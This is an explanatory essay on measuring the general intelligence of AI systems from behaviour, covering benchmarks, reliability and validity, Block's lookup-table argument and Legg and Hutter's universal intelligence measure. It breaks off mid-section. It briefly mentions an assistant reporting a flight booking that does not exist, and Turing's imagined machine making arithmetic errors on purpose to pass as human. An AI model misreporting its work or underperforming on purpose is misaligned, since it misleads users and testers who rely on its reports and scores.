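# Measuring the general intelligence of AI systems from their behaviour, and how reliable the scores are across tasks

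## What can an outside observer measure about a machine's intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write software, play games and carry out tasks on a computer, and the people who build, buy or regulate them want to know how capable they are. One way to find out is to give a system tasks and score the results. A behavioural measure of general intelligence is a statement about the system as a whole, based on its results across many kinds of task. Companies publish such scores when they release a new system, and researchers use them to compare systems and track progress over time.

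Most of the AI systems being tested are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to continue a passage and that developers then train further to follow instructions. Testers usually rely on black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. Developers often keep a system's internal workings private, and anyone who does look inside finds billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Because a black-box test doesn't depend on those workings, a tester can give the same test to two systems that have nothing in common inside, or to a person.

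### A working definition

Psychologists have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and found that the same features recurred. Intelligence belongs to an agent (anything that acts) dealing with an environment (whatever responds to its actions). It involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter combined these features by defining intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

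A coin game described in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) shows how an observer could apply the paper's informal definition of intelligence. The player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of tosses, and a player who notices the bias will switch to guessing two. The observer can score the player, which may be a program or a person, from the winnings alone. Legg and Hutter also turn the definition into a formula over every environment that a computer can simulate, but the informal version is enough to judge a test by.

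Most of the difficulty comes from the words "a wide range". Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. An observer could not learn this from their chess results alone.

Intelligence in this sense means only capability. It does not imply that a system is conscious or that its aims are good. A program that could empty bank accounts under many different security systems would score well. The psychologist Cyril Burt drew a similar distinction when he wrote about testing children, calling intelligence a quality "intellectual and not emotional or moral".

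### Turing's imitation game

The behavioural approach to machine intelligence goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

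In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator and the machine communicate by typed text, so the machine isn't judged on its appearance or voice. Text also lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator requests a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, which makes the game an early attempt to test general ability rather than one skill.

The game, though, measures how closely a machine resembles a person. Turing saw that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would fail. He called this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. His own sample sum illustrates this, perhaps by accident. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits half a minute and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later writes that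 a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. An observer who treated that answer as a test of arithmetic would therefore underrate the machine.

Philosophers still dispute whether behaviour alone could ever show intelligence. Turing thought his question could be answered without first solving the mysteries of consciousness.

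### The parts of a test

Modern tests are less theatrical. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a test as an input and grading logic that the tester applies to the output. For example, the input could be a request to book a flight.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book a seat on the cheapest morning flight from Lisbon to Oslo. That request, together with a criterion for success, is a task. The environment is the booking site, with its timetable and reservations database, or a copy made by the tester. The language model produces only text, so it needs software, called a harness, to turn that text into searches and clicks, send back the results and keep notes. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, perhaps two hundred, given to every system and scored by the same rule. Booking, changing and cancelling flights call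 on similar abilities, so they form a task family. Writing code and solving visual puzzles are two other families.

Scoring rules need careful design. An assistant can report that it booked a flight when no reservation exists, so Anthropic recommends checking the database rather than the assistant's final message. Even a careful rule can give the wrong result. On one flight-booking problem, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the rule marked it as a failure. A model may also fail tasks with a clumsy harness that it would complete with a good one, so the score measures the model and harness together.

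### From performance to capability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the task is to give short answers, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The tester observes which answers match and infers from them how well the system reasons.

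That inference runs from performance, which is what a system did in one test, to capability, which is what it can do under good conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophical literature, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This definition is awkward for an outside observer to apply because it depends on what the system would do, and the observer sees only what it did.

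A test score can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails from anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording. A language model can fail the same test by answering in the wrong format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant ability. Testers use the term elicitation for removing such obstacles by clarifying the instructions, allowing a workable format and supplying the tools the task needs. Human subjects often get instructions and practice trials as a matter of course, while models may get no such help. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, psychologists who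 test people worry about misleading failures as well as misleading successes, but researchers who test language models worry almost entirely about the successes.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, put the inference into symbols. They start from classical test theory, a statistical model of exams from the early twentieth century:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score that the tester wants, and ε is random error that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this model, because their scores also move in systematic ways, and they add terms for the movement:

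φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

The term s(x) is the shift that comes from the question's wording, r(h) is the shift from settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words, and g(c) is the shift from context, such as the standing instructions it receives. Suppose a system's true score is 70 and an awkward wording lowers its measured score by 10 points. Repeated runs might give 58, 62, 59 and 61, which average 60. A thousand more runs with the same wording would make the tester very sure of that average but wouldn't correct the 10-point error.

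### Reliability and validity

Testing specialists distinguish the reliability of a score from its validity. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines reliability as the consistency of scores over repeated applications of a procedure, and validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use.

In an invented example, a tester gives systems A, B and C the same kind of reasoning test every Monday. The test has 100 questions, each with a long passage to read, and a tight time limit. A reads fast and reaches 90 questions, B reaches 60, and C reaches 30. Of the questions they reach, A gets 60 per cent right, B 80 per cent and C 90 per cent. Each system's score varies by a point or so from week to week.

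| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 54 | 48 | 27 |
| Week 2 | 55 | 47 | 28 |
| Week 3 | 53 | 49 | 26 |
| Without the time limit | 60 | 80 | 90 |

The test is reliable because it ranks the systems in the same order every Monday. But that is exactly the wrong order for reasoning ability, because the systems' scores differ according to reading speed. For AI systems, the differences might not even reflect reading speed, since Jo and Wilson note that delays in a model's responses often come from hardware, network traffic or the way a server groups requests. The Monday scores would still be a good guide for someone choosing a system to skim documents against the clock. Validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, and the same scores can support one interpretation but not another.

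Some reliability is still necessary. If A scored 54 one week and 20 the next with nothing changed, we could conclude little from either score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, likewise describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for benchmarks, since a benchmark can return the same score repeatedly while covering only part of the ability it is meant to measure.

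Reliability is also much easier to check than validity, because the tester can repeat the test. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the test, for instance from whether the scores predict success in real work or agree with other tests of the same ability. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which would remove the need for such evidence. By that definition, no intelligence test could be invalid, and system A really would be the most intelligent of the three. That seems a good reason to want a definition that does not depend on the test.

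Researchers often publish benchmarks without checking whether the scores are reliable or whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks, all from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Newer benchmarks may be tested more thoroughly.

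### From a few tasks to many

Calling a measured ability "general" requires a further inference, from the questions on a benchmark to the much larger set its makers could have written. A different sample from that set would have given a somewhat different score. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *New Report*, which uses "benchmark accuracy" for success on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" for success across the larger set of similar questions. If a system gets 70 of 100 randomly drawn questions right, its benchmark accuracy is 70 per cent, but its generalized accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from about 61 to 79 per cent. NIST compared 22 leading language models and found that some pairs could differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not across the larger set.

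This calculation assumes that the questions are a fair sample, which is often untrue. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3 per cent of benchmarks took all their questions from easily available datasets, and another 27.0 per cent took some of them that way. Their example is a benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that scores well may not do as well on problems with larger numbers.

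These statistics work for similar questions, but they help much less with claims about general intelligence, which cover task families as different as flights, code and visual puzzles. No one has a list of all possible tasks to sample from at random, and the families used for testing are mostly those that are cheap to score or commercially useful. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a short set of tests can predict much about their other abilities. Testers cannot assume that this is also true of machines and need to check. Keller, Steed and Bergman list this among the field's open problems in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They observe that claims about "mathematical reasoning" often rest on accuracy on maths problems, and that some testers extend their results beyond the test setting without justification.

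### Three questions to ask of a score

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of draft guidance from January 2026, divides an evaluation into three stages, which are choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A reader can ask about each stage when, for example, a report gives an assistant's score on the flight-booking benchmark as 91 per cent.

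The strength of the evidence depends on which tasks the system faced. Handling two hundred requests for simple one-way tickets is weaker evidence of intelligence than handling a set that includes cancellations, missed connections and customers who change their minds.

An AI system's score on a set of tasks can change with the harness, the wording of the instructions, the time allowed and the number of attempts, so two systems tested under different conditions may not be comparable.

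The tester can report that the assistant completed 91 per cent of these requests, which is almost a plain observation. The tester might also infer that it would complete about nine in ten similar requests, but that depends on how the sample was chosen. The tester would need evidence from real customers to call the assistant a competent travel agent, and evidence from tasks unrelated to travel to call it highly intelligent.

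## Can behaviour alone show that a system is intelligent?

Suppose an assistant books flights, writes code, solves visual puzzles and converses well, and nobody can find a task it fails. No black-box test could give a better result, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that such a system might still have no intelligence. By intelligence he meant thinking or reasoning, however well or badly.

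### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block strengthened the behaviourist view of intelligence before attacking it. Turing's game relies on a human judge, who may credit a simple program with intelligence or reject an intelligent machine because its style seems odd. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and returning stock questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a better definition, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

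Block then described a machine with that capacity. English has finitely many words and a typist can enter only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

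The machine always replies sensibly, but it only matches strings of letters. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers'. If he is right, passing a conversational test does not guarantee intelligence, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Block extended the argument to robots, whose sensors could also deliver only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a finite time. Legg and Hutter observe in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that the objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour, as most intelligence tests do.

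Block did not require machines to think as people do, and he would have counted Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He also thought that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

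Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. An observer would then have to find some difference between the machine's conversation and an intelligent speaker's, but Block designed the machine so that an hour's conversation would seem to contain none.

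### Could the table exist?

Block raised an objection to his own argument, based on the number of possible conversations. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, then supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test uses a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a memorizing machine could survive a test. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so even a huge increase in storage adds very little time. Shieber assumed that speech carries about 17 bits a second. A machine with a store as large as the universe, packed to roughly the finest scale that physics recognises, could last 37 seconds. Making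 the store's radius ten times larger added 0.6 seconds. When he allowed for the time signals need to cross the store, the limit fell to 27 seconds. With a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, it was less than six seconds.

Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. He seems right about that, and Shieber agrees. But Shieber's result is still very useful to someone testing an actual machine, because it means that a machine that can converse sensibly for an hour on whatever comes up is not working from a complete table.

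A system might still work from a partial table. Block also imagined a hybrid that combines a smaller set of stored conversations with some tricks like ELIZA's, and it might pass for a bored person who rambles. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the argument must use an exhaustive table, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That is a fair rule for a machine that is supposed to pass every possible test, but real testers have to worry about hybrids, since a short or friendly conversation may never reach the gaps in the table. A fixed benchmark also needs only a small table, because two hundred questions and their answers fit in a small file. A system that has seen leaked test questions can therefore pass much as Block's machine does.

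### What a small system must contain

A system too small to store all its answers has to work some of them out. Philosophers often make this point against John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook. As Scott Aaronson sets out the reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a compact program that gave the same answers would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason, but Searle's story tempts readers to picture something like a giant table. Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to say whether compactness could determine whether a system has a mind. Hector Levesque goes further in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, arguing that even the behaviour of a much simpler room than Searle's is too complex to produce without the appropriate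 mental qualities.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that a Chinese speaker could ask Searle's room to multiply any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite rulebook that answers them all must contain a method of multiplication. This proof depends on numbers of unlimited length. An interrogator can name only finitely many numbers in an hour, and a large enough table would cover them all, so for a test of fixed length the argument again relies on physical limits.

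The argument from compression also proves less than Searle's critics want. A multiplication program compresses an endless set of answers into a few rules, and hardly anyone would say that it thinks. Compression rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't show how the system produces its answers instead.

Block considered defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He answered that adding this condition concedes his main point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition ambiguous. Some version of his machine might qualify if a system need only postpone the explosion, and human beings might not qualify if it must avoid the explosion altogether. He also suggested that a robot could compute a person's replies from a complete theory of that person's psychology without thinking at all. According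 to Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Block later said that this last claim went too far.

### Strong evidence without proof

Block's argument shows that passing a test does not logically guarantee intelligence. Testers rarely have such guarantees about anything. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) proposed accepting overwhelming evidence instead. He borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party questions another, partly at random, until the chance of being fooled is negligible.

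Suppose we credit a system with a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The tester draws k sequences at random and passes the system if it handles more than three-quarters of them. Shieber's formula then puts the chance of passing a system that falls short of the one-half standard below

e^(−k/16)

For 100 sequences, that is about 1 in 500. For 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

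The same reasoning rules out memorisation. If a system can reply sensibly to half of all possible minute-long conversations, it cannot be looking the replies up, because there are too many to store anywhere in the universe. Given this one modest assumption about physics, the tester can learn something about how the system works inside from its behaviour. This is probably the most useful answer to Block in practice.

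The tiny error rates hold only if the tester draws at random from everything an interrogator might say. Testers who write their own questions sample only from what occurs to them, and asking more of the same sort won't remove that bias. The tester must also cut the system off from outside help, because a relay like Jones could pass with almost no storage. Shieber notes that a machine could do this by secretly acting as the judge in a second test and borrowing the answers.

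Shieber claims to have defeated Block's argument, but not every possible objection to the test. He compares Block's view of intelligence to a cold and the opposing view to fluency in Italian. A cold has a hidden cause, so a child can fake the symptoms to get out of school. But nobody can speak perfect Italian for an hour without being fluent, because fluency is the ability to speak that way.

Intelligence in the sense of capability is closer to the Italian case. Block's machine really can converse for one hour, but its success on the stored conversations gives someone measuring capability no reason to expect success on any others.

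### Choi's intelligence density

Choi tries to put a number on this difference between storing answers and having a method. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

C(S) is the system's description length, the number of bits needed to specify its program and data. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. Choi defines independence using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine.

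Two systems that multiply numbers illustrate the measure. One stores every product in a table, at 7 bits per answer. The other stores only the one-digit table and about 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying, which together take roughly 800 bits. The three-digit row below extends Choi's example.

| Digits in each number | Possible questions | Size of full table (bits) | Density of table | Size of program (bits) | Density of program |
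|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 700 | 0.0095 | 800 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 0.00019 | 800 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 7,000,000 | 0.0000028 | 800 | 0.025 |

Choi prints a density of 0.00005 for the two-digit table, but the paper's own inputs give about 0.0002. The table's density starts slightly higher than the program's and then falls sharply, because the table's size grows in proportion to the number of questions while the logarithm in the numerator barely increases. The program's density keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi calculates a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a version of Block's machine that stores 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words each.

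The density at any one size is a poor guide to intelligence. A single logic gate scores 0.25, well above the multiplication program in the table, and Choi expects brains and large language models to have low densities in any one domain because they cover so many. Choi therefore says that a system "knows" a domain if its independent outputs increase without limit while its description length stays fixed.

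An outside observer cannot see either half of that condition directly. The observer sees only finitely many outputs, and Choi accepts that two systems with identical outputs over a finite domain can fall into different classes. For example, a circuit that adds 64-bit numbers gives the same answers as a general addition program on every pair of 64-bit numbers. By Choi's definition, only the program knows addition, because the circuit would need more gates to add longer numbers. The observer may not know the system's description length either.

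Choi advises testers to ask questions whose answers the system could not plausibly have memorised. This works well in arithmetic. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, so a system that correctly multiplies randomly chosen pairs must be calculating, or passing the work to something that does. It is much harder to tell which questions about history or law a language model could not have memorised answers to, so testers sometimes combine familiar parts in new ways.

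Independent outputs are also hard to count. A pseudo-random number generator produces a seemingly endless variety of numbers from one short rule, so Choi gives it a density near zero, but an observer who has not found the rule would count every number as new. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so observers can only approximate it, some better than others. The definition also leaves out correctness. Choi concedes that a source of truly random outputs technically meets the criterion, so a tester would still need a separate rule for judging whether answers are correct.

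*Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Fagan, 2026) proposes a similar measure, the ratio of successful output to the stored structure that supports it, which also distinguishes a lookup table from a compact program. Fagan calls this ratio "operational consciousness", but it measures how efficiently a system uses storage, and the stored structure is just as hard to observe from outside.

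### A black-box definition with a world-model inside

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, want a definition of intelligence that black-box tests alone can apply, so that nobody can dismiss a machine on the grounds that people think differently. Yet they also say that a lookup table can be extremely skilled at a task without any other intelligence. Their definition therefore has to include more than skill, and they add knowledge, planning and learning. With simplified symbols, it reads

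I = αK + βP/(γt) + δΔW + εΔf − ζΔt

K is the quality of the system's knowledge, meaning how closely its internal model of the world, W, matches the real one. P is the quality of its planning, meaning how near its chosen actions bring it to its goal, and t is the time it takes to choose them. The last three terms describe learning, meaning how much new data improves W and the planning procedure f, and how much it changes t. The Greek letters are weights that the tester sets.

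An observer could directly record only the time among these quantities. K compares the world with a model inside the system. P also depends on that model, because Sritriratanarak and Garcia judge a plan by what it would achieve in the world as the system represents it, and they count false predictions as failures of knowledge. Suppose the flight assistant books a connection that is too tight. It may have had the wrong minimum transfer time, or had the right one and planned badly. The formula assigns these mistakes to different terms, but the observer sees a missed flight in either case. Asking the assistant for the transfer time would help, though the observer would still be inferring the model from the assistant's answers.

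Sritriratanarak and Garcia acknowledge that they have not explained how to measure the terms, which they call the biggest challenge for their approach. They add that any measurement is relative to the observer, whose knowledge of the world is incomplete. For example, a chess program might discover a connection between chess and a distant branch of mathematics, and a tester who missed the connection would misjudge the program's model. They conclude that an absolute test of intelligence is probably impossible, but that tests relative to the observer's intelligence are probably possible. Such tests would be least reliable for systems that know more than their testers.

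## Can intelligence be one number over all possible tasks?

Legg and Hutter gave a formula for what an absolute test of intelligence would calculate, though such a test may be impossible to carry out. Their informal definition leaves open how wide the range of environments should be and how much each should count. The formula includes every environment that a computer can simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. The result is a single number for any agent, which they call its universal intelligence.

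### The formula term by term

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that is higher when the agent is doing better. In the coin game, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot assume that every system understands instructions, which is also why animal trainers use food.

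The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Totals can mislead if the tester stops too early. Suppose a hasty agent soon finds an action that gives a reward of 0.9 a turn and repeats it for ever. A patient agent explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 a turn, and then knows how to get 1.0. After 100 turns the hasty agent has about 90 and the patient agent 36, but after 1,000 turns the patient agent leads by 936 to 900. If the tester discounts later rewards by, say, 5 per cent a turn, an agent plans only about 20 turns ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so how much of the reward comes early and how much late depends on the environment.

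The set E contains all such environments whose behaviour a computer can calculate. These environments can involve chance, because a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics falls outside this set, so an agent that copes with a wide range of computable environments should also cope with the real world.

Because E is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) depends on the environment's Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers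 and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Because simple environments have more weight, an agent that expects simple rules will earn more reward on average.

Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment could produce complicated observations and still give the full reward whatever the agent did, so an agent that did nothing would succeed.

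Legg and Hutter checked the formula by working out how it ranks several imaginary agents and one real one, Deep Blue. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because the rules of chess take many bits to describe and the machine can do nothing else. A basic learner, which keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, would score higher. That learner fails at a game that rewards only alternating between two actions, because it does not remember its last move, so an agent with a slightly longer memory scores higher still. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run. AIXI weights every computable environment that fits its experience so far by simplicity, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

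Legg and Hutter would call a system highly intelligent even if it succeeded across this whole range of environments by consulting a gigantic lookup table like Block's, because they care only about how well the system works.

### How a change of reference machine reverses a ranking

The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language, and every language makes some things quicker to describe than others.

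In a simplified example, only three environments exist: a coin game, a maze and a card game. Their shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on machine 1, and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on machine 2. Real descriptions would be far longer, but small numbers keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
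| Maze | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Card game | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Score on machine 1** | 0.4375 | 0.5375 | | |
| **Score on machine 2** | 0.70 | 0.20 | | |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.2/2 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.4375. Agent B does well only in the coin game but still scores higher, because that game carries more weight than the maze and the card game together. On machine 2, agent A wins easily, although both agents are unchanged and collect the same rewards.

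Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents. A well-known theorem limits how much switching machines can lengthen any description to the length of the translation program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. A fixed difference matters little for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but the formula for universal intelligence uses the length as an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

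In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Hibbard showed that the measure is biased unless the tester restricts the choice of machine. He also proved a "No Free Lunch" result for a finite version of the measure. In such theorems, all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter had already replied to critics that these theorems do not apply to their formula, because it does not weight environments equally. That reply is correct, but without unequal weights the formula might not distinguish a clever agent from a foolish one.

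### Leike and Hutter's rigged machines

Eight years after the original definition, Leike and Hutter (2015) analysed a version of the measure with discounted rewards in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that a reference machine chosen to distort the results can produce almost any ranking.

One of their constructions depends only on an agent's first action. It uses an environment in which the first action AIXI would take, when set up for some ordinary reference machine, leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. Any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever. This environment is computable, so there is a reference machine that gives it a weight of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for everything else. On that machine, AIXI and any other agent that always opens with the same action score at most 0.001, while any agent that always opens with a different action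 scores at least 0.999.

The same trick can also raise an agent's score. For any computable way of behaving, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that works normally as long as the agent behaves that way, but never gives reward again after the first departure. If this environment carries enough weight, the chosen behaviour scores close to the maximum, even if it consists of doing nothing. For agents with a limited lifetime, they also found a machine on which every agent gets the same score, because its programs scramble the agent's actions so thoroughly that the actions have no effect on expected reward.

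In the three-environment example, reversing the lengths raised agent A's score from 0.4375 to 0.70. Leike and Hutter use machines that shift scores in the same way on a larger scale, and conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

They regard these machines as unnatural, and a sensible tester would never pick one, but nobody had found a principled way to exclude them. Markus Müller had earlier tried to identify the most natural group of universal machines from how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, some standard machine using short translation programs. Somebody would then have to choose the standard machine. Even then, requiring short translations might not offer much protection, because one of the rigged machines could imitate an ordinary one with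 about 10 extra bits and still make AIXI follow the prescribed behaviour whenever the expected reward for doing so was above one-thousandth.

### What defenders of the measure reply

Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to have little effect on very capable agents. Natural choices of machine also had little effect on how their simple imaginary agents ranked. Their expectation is reasonable but unproven, and it depends on a notion of "natural" that nobody has defined mathematically.

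Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that AIXI will score highly on any machine if it can first practise on sample environments. Practice would probably solve the heaven-and-hell case, since AIXI could learn which opening move leads to hell. But it might not help an AIXI that starts with the wrong assumptions. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on a rigged machine may never explore because it expects exploring to lead to hell, so it cannot discover its mistake.

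A tester could also give up neutrality and choose a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Legg and Veness discuss this option but note that such a machine would be much harder to develop. The option would appeal to people who have to use the systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge about it. Google's self-driving software would drive a car better than an AIXI with no experience of roads, but would do worse at almost anything else. A system can therefore beat another on average over all computable worlds and still do worse on average over the worlds people live in. Prior knowledge complicates such comparisons, which is one reason Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes measuring how efficiently a system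 learns new skills.

There is also no program that can calculate K in every case, a problem that Choi's intelligence density shares. To find the shortest program that does a job, one would have to run all the shorter candidates, but some of them never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. A tester who finds a 40-bit description of an environment therefore knows that K is at most 40, but may never learn whether a 30-bit description exists.

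Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a practical test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, though no one can check for every possible pattern. If they had defined it as one that passes a fixed set of checks, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good one, since developers can tune a system to a fixed benchmark in the same way. But it answers only the complaint that K is incomputable. It does not address the problem that a ranking of agents depends on the tester's choice of programming language, because the definition of a random sequence does not depend on that choice.

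In practice, a tester can replace K with a computable quantity. A common choice is Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 30. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the 1990s to build the C-test, in which people continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. It alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that skips every second letter. People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. However, the C-test does not require exploration or planning, and Legg and Hutter criticise it for testing only passive observation.

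### Two other ways to get a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed in 2008 to measure a system by how far it pushes the world towards outcomes it prefers. The observer ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved, and takes the logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good)

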